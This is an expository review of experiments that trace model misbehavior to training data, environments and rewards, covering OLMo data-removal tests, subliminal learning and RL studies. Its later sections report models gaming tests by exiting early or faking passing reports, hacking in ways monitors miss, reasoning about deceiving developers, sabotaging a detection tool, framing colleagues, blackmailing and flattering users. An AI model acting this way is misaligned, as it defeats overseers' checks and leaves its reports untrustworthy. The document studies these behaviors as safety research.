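Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found an even larger gap between deleting and editing in SFT data. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. In a test of safety refusals, OLMo 2 7B with the original training scored 0.792 on a benchmark of harmful jailbreak prompts, where higher is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal gave 0.784. Taking the examples that supposedly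 strengthened refusal and replacing their responses with refusals gave 0.880, though the model also became much more likely to refuse benign requests.

In one arm of their experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the responses to randomly chosen prompts with ones that discouraged refusal, and the safety score fell from 0.792 to 0.346. Those examples had no special connection with refusal before the edit. Editing can therefore introduce a new cause, so a large effect from editing does not show that the original examples mattered.

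### Removing whole source models

To find out where the bad pairs came from, Xiao and Aranguri looked at each of the 20 language models that had written responses and calculated what share of its accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the largest shares, and retrained.

The most successful ranking was a variant that compared each pair with all 150 directions separately and used the closest match. It selected two InternLM 2.5 models, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o. Removing their pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses by 85% to 1.17%, the lowest in the study, without reducing mathematical performance (GSM8K was 74.2%). Removing the pairs from the four models selected by the original activation ranking lowered the rate to 2.33%.

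This is a good practical result, but it identifies the cause less precisely. The four models wrote the accepted response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the deletion also covered pairs in which they wrote only the rejected one. Just 1,130 of their accepted responses were among the top 3,000, so most of the deleted data was not especially suspect. The researchers report no comparison run that removed the pairs from four randomly chosen source models. Such a run would show how much of the drop came from losing so much data or from having fewer kinds of response.

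Ranking by toxicity score picked out four entirely different models, and removing those lowered the rate to 3.03%. The reductions from the two removals add up to 11.06 percentage points, more than the original rate of 7.63%. Overlap may explain part of this, because a pair with one response from each group would be removed in both tests. The result also makes it hard to attribute the fault to any particular set of four models.

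### What remained after removal

None of the changes returned the model to the SFT checkpoint's near-zero rate of harmful responses. Deleting 30,000 pairs still left over a third of the original behavior. Judge errors are unlikely to explain much of this, since the same judge flagged almost no harmful responses from the SFT model on the same prompts.

The ranking may have missed some of the bad pairs, and an average of 150 directions could overlook pairs that match only one kind of harmful request. The best result came from the variant that looks for single close matches, which seems to support this. But using that variant to delete 30,000 individual pairs gave a rate of 4.52%, well above the 2.86% for the averaged direction. Many ordinary pairs, which reward the model for following detailed instructions, may also each contribute a little to the fault. Deleting only pairs with harmful requests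 would not remove that influence.

Xiao and Aranguri say their main limitation is that they studied one model family and one behavior. Each arm of the experiment required repeating DPO in full, so they tested one fault thoroughly instead of several superficially. The larger OLMo 2 32B had the same fault at a higher rate, 25%, but the retraining results are for the 7B model. The main evaluation prompts also share a narrow format, and the check with more varied formatting instructions used only ten prompts. In OLMo 3 7B, the researchers found that DPO had raised harmful compliance in role-play from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they did not test whether removing data would reverse the increase. Other removal tests on OLMo 3 have been less successful.

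### Finding planted examples

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid unsafe examples among 41,573 harmless conversations used for fine-tuning. In one version, they added 97 examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user interactions, in which an unsafe prompt received an unsafe response. They also added 127 examples in which an unsafe prompt received a safe response. These made the unsafe examples harder to find, because a method that flagged every unsafe prompt would also have removed useful safety training. A second version used 65 unsafe and 121 safe examples from another dataset. The paper gives the share of unsafe examples as below 0.025%, but the share calculated from its counts is about 0.2%.

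The researchers ranked training examples by gradient similarity. Starting from the model's harmful outputs worked poorly because a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, which obscure the signal from the few unsafe parts. They therefore had a safety classifier flag fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and searched for other examples with gradients similar to those of the confirmed ones. A revised version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses the same problem by giving neutral words less weight in the comparison.

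Pan and colleagues removed the 100 highest-ranked examples, retrained, and report that the resulting models were safer across their experiments. The data contained only 65 unsafe examples, so at least 35 of those removed must have been harmless, which means the method did not need to be exact. They saw similar improvements in a separate experiment on gender bias, where the outputs were short enough to trace directly.

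They compared their method with moderation classifiers, not with random deletion. The lack of a random-deletion comparison matters less here than it would have for OLMo 2, because 100 random examples would contain, on average, only about 0.25 unsafe examples. The small evaluation is a greater weakness. The first version used 30 held-out prompts and the second used 20, so one changed response moves the measured rate by 3.3 or 5 percentage points. An evaluation of this size can detect a large improvement but not a small one.

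*DATE-LM* includes a similar test that removes only 30 examples. In one setup, choosing them by gradient similarity made the retrained model safer than choosing them with the classifier WildGuard. The scores are averages over five rounds of sampling responses, which reduces noise from sampling but not from training.

Removal can also reduce a broader kind of misbehavior if the researchers know that the data is bad. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It used attribution to remove the most influential data to make the model less "evil", as rated by a judge model, and removed the least influential data to make it more so. The paper's own method, which traces a concept inside the model instead of particular outputs, performed best on all four datasets.

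### Recognizable bad examples

The successful removals from mixed datasets had an unusually clear target. In OLMo 2, each suspect pair matched a harmful request with an accepted response that complied, so the pairs visibly taught the behavior the evaluation measured. A judge model with a one-line instruction to rate toxicity could find enough of them that removing them halved the rate of that behavior. In the work by Pan and colleagues, a classifier and a human reader could find the first few planted examples, which then helped locate the others.

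These behaviors were also narrow enough to have few other sources. The SFT version of OLMo 2 almost never complied, so nearly all of the behavior must have come from the DPO data. But a model can learn a general tendency to refuse harmful requests from many kinds of example. When Luo and colleagues deleted the SFT examples that supposedly did most to strengthen refusal in OLMo 2 7B, the safety score on jailbreak prompts fell from 0.792 to 0.784. Deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.763.

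## Why does removing suspect data sometimes change nothing?

Many of a model's habits don't come from obviously bad training examples, and removing suspect data often has no effect on them. In the post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors that a version of OLMo 3 showed more often after SFT. They expected that deleting 5% or 10% of the data would be enough, but for six of the seven, deleting the examples that looked most responsible generally worked no better than deleting examples at random.

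### Seven behaviors in OLMo 3

Repeating OLMo 3's full SFT for every arm of the experiment would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee ran a smaller version. They started with the 7B model from the end of mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample that kept the proportions of the dataset's categories. They used LoRA with a rank of 64. The rank limits the size of the small matrices that LoRA trains, and a higher rank allows a more complex change to the model.

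The seven behaviors were using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Each behavior had 100 test questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

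Rosser and Lee then ranked the training examples for each behavior in four ways. The first used EK-FAC, an approximation that makes influence functions practical to compute for large networks. The second compared internal activations, following the OLMo 2 work. The third used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate responses that strongly showed the behavior from responses that did the opposite. For the fourth, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every example from −5 to 5. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% of examples, and later the top 25%, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random.

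Targeted deletion clearly reduced only refusal. Probe-based deletion also seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on every other behavior too. Fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant, so the drop is weak evidence that the deleted data caused those mentions.

Deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained similar wording, and only 1.2% contained the word "feeling". However, Rosser and Lee had told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influence, so its top 2,500 may not have included all 50. Finding those 50 by keyword and deleting them would test more directly whether the wording itself matters.

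For both-sides framing, they also used the judge's ranking to delete more and more of the data. The behavior weakened, but no faster than when they deleted examples at random.

Rosser and Lee also trained the model on the coding problems alone. All the behaviors except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent. A model trained only on code can therefore come to lean liberal and present both sides of a question, even though programming exercises rarely involve either.

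Training on coding data alone did not increase refusal. The behavior returned when Rosser and Lee added back the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. A random quarter would also contain some refusals, so a fair comparison for this add-back test would add back random examples. Still, refusal passed both a removal test and an add-back test, while the other six behaviors failed the removal test.

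### A control with a known cause

Such failures may occur because the methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test on a case where they knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete. They measured each model's misalignment rate from 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions.

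| Method of deletion | Bad examples deleted | Harmless examples deleted | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

In the control experiment, the judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and deleting the examples it picked removed the misalignment completely. The probe did almost as well. Rosser and Lee kept the methods as similar as they could to the main experiment's, and the judge's instructions differed only in the rubric. The control therefore rules out a general breakdown, such as a fault in the retraining code or a judge that cannot recognize bad examples. It also shows that this kind of removal test can detect a large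 effect.

EK-FAC's failure on the seven behaviors is weak evidence about where those behaviors came from, because the 1.79-point difference between EK-FAC and random deletion is about what chance could produce with 800 answers. EK-FAC also deleted more bad examples than the activation comparison did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. The examples it missed may have been unusually influential, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

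The control was also much easier than the main task. Half of its data was bad, while only 0.2% of the main task's data contained the wording about feelings. All the bad examples in the control were also about finance, so a method could have scored well by recognizing the topic, without being able to tell good advice from bad. Success on the control does not guarantee that the method would find a few dozen examples responsible for a behavior among 25,000 varied ones.

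### Four explanations

In OLMo 3, the data left after removal was enough to sustain the behaviors, but this redundancy does not explain why so many unrelated examples could produce the same habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned the behaviors before SFT or that their cause is spread thinly across all the SFT data. The ranking could also have missed the responsible examples, or the short training run might not show what full SFT would do. Each explanation makes different predictions.

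| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model learned the behavior earlier | Almost any assistant-like data brings it out, and the earlier checkpoint already shows it under the right conditions |
| Many ordinary examples each contribute a little | The behavior weakens as data is lost, whichever examples go, and having another model write the responses changes it |
| The ranking missed the responsible examples | A better ranking succeeds, as does an edit that needs no ranking |
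| The short run misrepresents full SFT | The same deletions work in full SFT |

The result with coding data fits the first two explanations. Training on code may have shifted the model into the role of an assistant, along with the habits it already associated with that role. Or the coding examples may have contained faint traces of each habit. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the model more closely before SFT.

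### Elicited and taught behaviors

Training sometimes elicits a behavior the model could already produce, making it appear by default, rather than teaching the model a new behavior from the training data. When training elicits the behavior, deleting SFT examples has little effect because almost any of the remaining ones can still bring it out.

Fine-tuning can elicit text far outside the fine-tuning data. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* reports that models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories elicited almost no such passages. The models had memorized the other books in pretraining, so searching the fine-tuning data would not have turned them up.

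Rosser and Lee think something similar happened in OLMo 3. Its mid-training data already included instructions, worked reasoning and the Tülu 3 dataset, which the developers later reused when building the SFT data. At that stage, the model could have formed an assistant persona, a bundle of habits that tend to appear together. SFT would then make the model adopt the persona more reliably, along with its habits.

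To test this, they looked for the behaviors in the mid-trained model. It often wandered off task, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers. A behavior could therefore look new after SFT just because the model had become better at staying in the assistant role. To account for this, they looked at the usable answers separately and tried starting the model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning. For some behaviors, these adjustments eliminated the gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models. A gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, and starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal.

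In another test, they took responses from the published OLMo 3 reasoning model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviors were generic chatbot habits that the mid-trained model already had, but that SFT had taught refusal and validation of feelings. The refusal result agrees with the rise in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues found during SFT in a related OLMo 3 model.

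This account explains six of the seven behaviors well. It does not explain validation of feelings, which persisted after deletion even though the tests suggest that SFT taught it.

A stricter test starts from a model with no assistant persona. One of the researchers said in the post's comments that they had repeated key experiments from the checkpoint before OLMo 3's mid-training because much of that mid-training resembles the SFT data. Only 0.6% of that checkpoint's responses were usable as assistant answers. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the earlier experiments, the model became a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors.

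Deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings when Rosser and Lee removed 10% of the data. Training on a narrow category of data also reproduced less of the assistant's behavior. Both results fit the idea that mid-training had supplied part of the persona. But Rosser and Lee still found the effect of deletion surprisingly small, and models that scored lower on a behavior often scored lower as assistants too, so mid-training seems to be only part of the explanation.

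### A cause spread across the data

If a behavior comes from many small contributions, deleting the highest-ranked examples removes only a small part of the cause. The slow decline in both-sides framing fits this pattern, because the model lost the behavior at about the same pace whichever examples were removed. The decline could also mean that less training made the model a less consistent assistant.

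Another reader of the post said their team had seen a similar effect in earlier research. They had removed every sample that looked as if it might pass on a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, and the preference persisted. The reader suspected that features scattered through the text in uninterpretable ways had strengthened a persona that held the preference. One of the researchers replied that subtle differences in meaning were more likely, and that an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document slightly favored it. If so, a better judge could in principle find the cause, but removing it might require deleting the entire dataset.

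Experiments on Gemini offer better evidence about diffuse causes because they replaced responses as well as deleting them. Google DeepMind had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT combined, which leaves open how much each contributes. To separate the two, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data but varied the teacher model, using either OLMo 3's original responses or new ones from other models.

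Two traits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the SFT responses but not when the model trained on the original ones. If pretraining had fixed these traits in place, they should have appeared whoever wrote the responses. A third trait, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended little on who wrote them. A single persona that SFT simply switches on would not easily explain these differences.

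The researchers then mixed the two sets of responses at random. Date confusion increased smoothly with the share written by Gemini, which suggests that many responses contributed. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts was enough to cause the confusion. Using Gemini's responses for all the other prompts did not cause it if the 734 kept their original OLMo responses. But when the researchers removed the 734 prompts entirely and kept Gemini's other responses, the confusion remained almost unchanged.

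A model trained without those prompts learns how to treat dates from the rest of the data, where Gemini's other responses apparently cause the same confusion. Replacing Gemini's responses with the original OLMo ones gives the model direct examples of ordinary behavior, so it does more than remove suspect data, as swapping labels did in OLMo 2. The test that used Gemini's responses on only the 734 prompts is the stronger evidence that those responses can cause the confusion. Blackmail increased when Gemini's responses were used on just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, where at least one of the two models refused.

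These results also show why a ranking can fail. The researchers point out that attribution methods are usually designed to predict the effect of removing a little data, which is close to zero when a behavior has redundant causes.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that shows no sign of it, as when number sequences gave a student model its teacher's preference for owls. The cause can still be concentrated in particular tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that looked for the tokens where the teacher and student would make different predictions. Masking these tokens during fine-tuning, so that the student did not learn from them, eliminated the effect. Comparing the two models could therefore locate a cause that no human reader would notice.

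Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. They ran the number-sequence experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with several animals, using 10,000 sequences for each dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favorite animal was. Training on sequences from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 20.8% with LoRA at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. Other animals had different best ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the model's weights.

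The effect also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% rate came from a model trained and evaluated with the same default prompt, which introduces it as Qwen. Without that prompt during evaluation, the rate was 12.9%. When the prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both stages, the rate reached 97.9% at rank 8. An experimenter who evaluated the model with a different prompt could therefore easily miss the effect.

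It is too early to attribute every case to LoRA. The original experiments found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues could therefore study only models with public weights. They focused on favorite animals and found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Subliminal learning requires closely matched starting models, so it probably does not explain the failed deletions in OLMo 3. OLMo 3's SFT responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which other developers built separately. The Gemini researchers rejected this explanation for a similar reason, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. In both cases, the hidden cause is more likely to involve patterns of meaning or style that one model can learn from another without sharing its weights.

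### Errors in the ranking

Removing suspect data may also change nothing because the data was ranked poorly, especially if examples were scored one at a time. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, traced abilities in OLMo 3 7B back to its pretraining data and found scores for individual documents too noisy to show which parts of the data supported which abilities. Combining the scores into 576 groups by topic and format gave a clearer pattern. Making the model unlearn a highly ranked topic, such as literature for social reasoning, harmed the matching ability more than unlearning a random baseline from within the topic did. This evidence is partial and concerns abilities rather than misbehavior, but it suggests that deleting whole categories might work better than deleting the highest-scoring examples from all of them.

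A ranking error cannot explain the result with coding data, since Rosser and Lee chose that data by category. It also should not matter for bold text, which a program can find by its asterisks. Rosser and Lee removed the bold marks from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This looks like some of the best evidence that they had not merely deleted the wrong examples.

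However, a commenter on the post disputed the result after a quick replication with Claude's help. The commenter understood that Rosser and Lee had removed bold marks only from the coding data, and found that removing them from "the right data" did reduce bold text. The replication also failed to reproduce the original rise in answers with bold text, from 29% before SFT to 96% after it, because the starting model already used bold in 69%. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and that different questions could explain the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the experiment with the same code and questions, the bold result is weaker evidence than the result with coding data.

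### Limits of the short training run

The short run also fell far short of reproducing OLMo 3's SFT. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Such a brief run may mostly teach the model to stay in the role of an assistant, which almost any example can help with. Training on a hundred times as many examples might also teach specific habits from specific data, and deleting that data could then have more effect. Using LoRA could also make a difference, as it does for subliminal learning. Rosser and Lee say they kept the run short because they had limited computing power, and their results do not rule out that deletion would work better in full SFT.

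The post's title also claims more than the experiments support. One commenter called it mildly misleading but welcomed experimental evidence for what had been "street knowledge". One of the researchers replied that they associated data filtering with post-training, and agreed that the work was not relevant to pretraining.

Filtering can work very well in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens about an unwanted subject became more effective as training compute increased. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. Knowledge of a specialized subject comes mostly from text about that subject, which gives a filter a clearer target than a general habit such as presenting both sides does. A model trained from scratch on filtered data also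 has no earlier training in which it could have learned the material.

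## How are suspected training environments and rewards tested?

In reinforcement learning (RL), the suspected cause is usually an environment or a reward component. The model learns from text it writes itself while attempting tasks. An experimenter can remove the suspected cause and retrain, but this also changes what the model later writes in every other environment.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is to drop the environment, which is like deleting a block of data. This removes the loophole but also the legitimate practice the environment provided. A model can still learn a lot about coding from an environment with a faulty grader, so a model trained without it may cheat less only because it is worse at coding.

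Repairing the grader closes the loophole but keeps the task, so it is the counterpart of a minimal edit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass by exiting the program before the tests run or by hardcoding the expected outputs. Its control models train on the same environment with all these vulnerabilities patched. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models that had already been through character training, uses a looser control. Its control models fix bugs in environments that restore the original tests before grading, so editing the tests earns no reward.

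A repair can have a side effect if the task has no honest solution. Many RL methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts with each other. In one common method, GRPO, the training signal for attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r_i* is its reward, and the other two terms are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, no attempt is better than average, and the task teaches nothing. Patching an impossible task therefore has almost the same effect as dropping it. To test the loophole alone, the experimenter would also have to make the task solvable.

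The third option is to set a reward component's weight to zero. The total reward is typically a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Removing one component therefore also gives the others more influence. If a model flatters less after training without a reward for user approval, the approval reward may have caused the flattery, or a reward for accuracy may now count for more.

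*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) trains models that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. These models can cheat by nominally using the direct mode while still reasoning at length in the answer. When the researchers removed the parts of the reward that guard against this, the supposedly direct answers grew much longer after a certain point in training. This is good evidence that the safeguard had been working, but the researchers inferred the cheating partly from the length of the answers, which is an imperfect sign of it.

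Finally, an experimenter can change only the instructions the model sees during training, keeping the environment and reward the same. If the prompt permits a shortcut, the model can take the same actions for the same reward without disobeying. This tests whether the misbehavior depends on what taking the shortcut implies about the model. The educational requests in the insecure-code experiment served a similar purpose.

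### Why reinforcement learning is harder to test

When an experimenter deletes examples from a fixed dataset, the remaining examples stay exactly as they were. In RL, the attempts *y_t* at step *t* come from the model's current weights *θ_t*, and the next weights depend on those attempts:

$$y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, g(y_t)$$

Here *π* is the model's distribution over possible attempts, *g* is the update that the rewarded attempts produce, and *η* sets the size of that update. After the point where the removed environment would first have changed the weights, attempts in every other environment can also differ from those in the original run.

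Suppose two coding environments share a loophole that lets the model edit the tests. A model trained on both learns to exploit the loophole in the first environment and soon does the same in the second. If the first environment is removed, the model has to learn the exploit in the second, which may take longer. An experimenter who measures the behavior early would see a large drop and might conclude that the first environment was the cause, but the drop might disappear with more training.

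Discovery is also partly a matter of luck, because training can only reinforce a hack that the model has tried. If each attempt has a probability *p* of stumbling on the hack, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the hack, a run of 20,000 attempts has an 86% chance of finding it, and a run of 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance. A run can therefore miss the hack by chance, so one retrained model that never cheats is weak evidence that the removed environment was responsible.

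The timing of the measurement matters even within one run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports RL experiments on open models by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. In a number of long runs, a model learned to hack, then its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and then it learned to hack again more robustly. The researchers do not know why. A removal test that compared models during the collapse would give a misleading result.

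Researchers can hold the other data constant by saving all the attempts from the original run, deleting those from the suspected environment, and retraining on the rest as a fixed dataset. But the remaining attempts may already contain the misbehavior, because the model that produced them had also trained in the suspected environment. The retrained model could learn the misbehavior from those attempts, and the test would then miss a real cause.

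The habit may also come from outside RL. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, raised or lowered how often the model hacked. Earlier RL is another possible source, so *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, the last generation before RL with automatically checked answers became a standard part of training. Any hacking these models show should then come from the experiment.

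### Reward hacking and broader misalignment

The best-known experiment on this question tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks makes a model misaligned in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding environments from the company's own production training. The models could cheat by exiting before the tests ran, replacing the test report with a passing one, or returning an object that evaluated as equal to any expected answer.

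A model might never find these hacks by itself, so the researchers gave it information about them. In one setting, the system prompt described the hacks. In the other, they trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the hacks, such as invented articles, before RL began. They report that training on these documents did not cause misalignment without the later RL.

The researchers measured misalignment with six evaluations. In some, they asked the model about its goals or its views on AI safety, or gave it the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. In the others, they tested whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, frame a colleague, or accept an offer to copy itself out of its developer's control. They also used the model as a coding agent on their own project.

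The models learned to reward hack, and misalignment rose at about the same time. When asked about its goals, one model reasoned about deceiving its developers in half of its responses. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The coding environments had not included any instructions to deceive or sabotage.

The shared timing is only a correlation, so the other arms matter more.

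| Change | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the model from hacking | The broader misalignment did not appear | Whether hacking was necessary |
| Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable | Hacking stayed above 99%, but misalignment fell by 75–90% | Whether it mattered that hacking was forbidden |
| Adding ordinary chat-based safety training afterwards | The model behaved well in chat, but not in agentic tasks | Whether later training can suppress the misalignment |
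| Adding more varied safety training | Misalignment fell more widely | Whether broader training suppresses it better |

Preventing the hacking is the closest of these to a removal test, because it takes away the suspected cause before the model can learn from it. Closing the loopholes is a cleaner test than penalizing attempts that a monitor flags, because it adds nothing to training. The penalty is a new reward component, which might itself teach the model to behave better or to hide what it does.

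*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when researchers penalized or filtered out attempts flagged by a monitor, models hacked much less in ways the monitor could detect but still hacked at high rates in ways it could not. An experimenter who used the same monitor to measure the result would wrongly think that the hacking had nearly gone. The researchers' own method directs what the model learns from hacking into a separate set of added weights, which they delete after training. One type of hack appeared in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion, and the rate of all hacking was close to zero afterwards.

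Changing the instruction to permit hacking, a form of inoculation prompting, tests whether misalignment comes from hacking that the model understands to be forbidden. It does not test the removal of reward hacking itself, since the model still hacked almost every time. Misalignment fell sharply even though the hacking continued, so the hacks themselves cannot explain most of the broader misbehavior. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to act like a rule-breaking assistant more generally, and that permission prevents this generalization. Because 10–25% of the misalignment remained, either this explanation is incomplete or the instruction did not fully work.

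Inoculation can also prevent the narrow behavior itself when a model is fine-tuned on fixed examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that was trained on demonstrations of hacking, with prompts that requested the hacks, and did not learn to hack. In the production RL experiment, by contrast, the model kept hacking in the training environments, and the benefit appeared outside them.

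The permission also seems to need to be an instruction in the task itself, and a general statement that hacking is fine apparently does less. *Shallow Beliefs* tried the same reframing with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being an aligned model. The researchers trained four models per condition with the documents and five with prompts. They concluded that the documents did not inoculate the models against misalignment from reward hacking.

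Safety training applied after a model has learned to misbehave suppresses the misbehavior rather than removing its cause, so its success or failure is little evidence about what that cause was. Suppression can also look more effective than it is. After the chat-based safety training, misalignment remained in agentic work, and an evaluation made up of chat questions would have missed it.

### The same experiment on open models

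Outside researchers cannot inspect Anthropic's environments or models, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with public ones. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Their control model went through the same RL with the hacks disabled.

When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most of the training settings. Most became more willing than their controls to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague, but results on the other evaluations changed little. GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any increase. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, which could have masked an effect.

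The synthetic documents gave less consistent results. Both Olmo models learned to hack from them, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Two runs of the 7B Olmo model had average misalignment rates of 12.8% and 10.0%, the highest among the models trained with documents alone. However, the repaired control also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so it is less clear that hacking caused the increase. Some results also varied widely between the two runs, which differed only in their seed. One run framed a colleague in 65% of tests and the other in 39%.

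In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any RL. This contradicts the Anthropic result and makes the documents a second possible cause. Comparing a hacking model with the original model would lead researchers to attribute the documents' effect to RL. Comparing it with a control that was also trained on the documents would avoid this error.

Inoculation prompting did not clearly work either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the system prompt, including ones that asked it to hack, said hacking was acceptable, or called hacking misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six. Models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of monitor disruption and of framing a colleague, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But they did only one run per prompt, so this result could easily be due to chance.

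The open models may have differed because they associate reward hacking with bad character less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular assistant. The three hacks were also easy to memorize, and a model that has memorized a trick may learn little about cheating in general. Olmo 32B also seems to generalize weakly, since fine-tuning it on insecure code raised its average misalignment by only about 4 points. Some of the gap may also come from how misalignment was measured. The researchers replaced the original judge with a stricter one because the original had counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. They dropped the evaluation about the model's goals for a similar reason. They also dropped the one about the model copying itself, because a model had to decode a cipher to misbehave, which left most open models with a rate of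 zero.

Failed RL runs can also make a comparison uneven. *It's Just a Small Weapon* excludes one reward-hacking run because the model's reasoning was missing on most turns and only 11% of its answers on one evaluation were usable. The design has three reward-hacking runs for each model but only one control run, so it cannot show how much results vary between control runs.

### Developers' own diagnoses

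AI developers have the environments, rewards and checkpoints needed for removal tests, also called controlled ablations, but their published explanations of misbehavior rarely include one. Developers more often describe a correlation between training and behavior instead, or a rollback, which restores an earlier model and so undoes every recent change.

| Case | What the developer blamed | Main evidence | Retraining without the suspect |
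|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | Several changes combined, including a reward based on user ratings | The behavior followed the update | None reported; OpenAI rolled the model back |
| Goblin mentions (2026) | A reward for the "Nerdy" personality | An audit of reward scores and trends during training | OpenAI changed later training but reported no controlled comparison |
| Attack on Hugging Face (2026) | Rewards for cheating, probing and improvised communication | A review of the model's attempts during training | None reported |
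| Claude Mythos Preview's notes to a "reviewer" (2026) | Particular environments and a reward for honesty | The notes resembled what the environments encouraged | Anthropic went back three days and changed the environments, but gave no before-and-after rates |
| Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning (2026) | No single cause | A review of training and a comparison of two training branches | Anthropic tested adding environments, not removing a suspect |

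#### GPT-4o's flattery

The rollback of GPT-4o shows that something in the April 2025 update made the model more flattering, but it cannot show which part was responsible because the update combined several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

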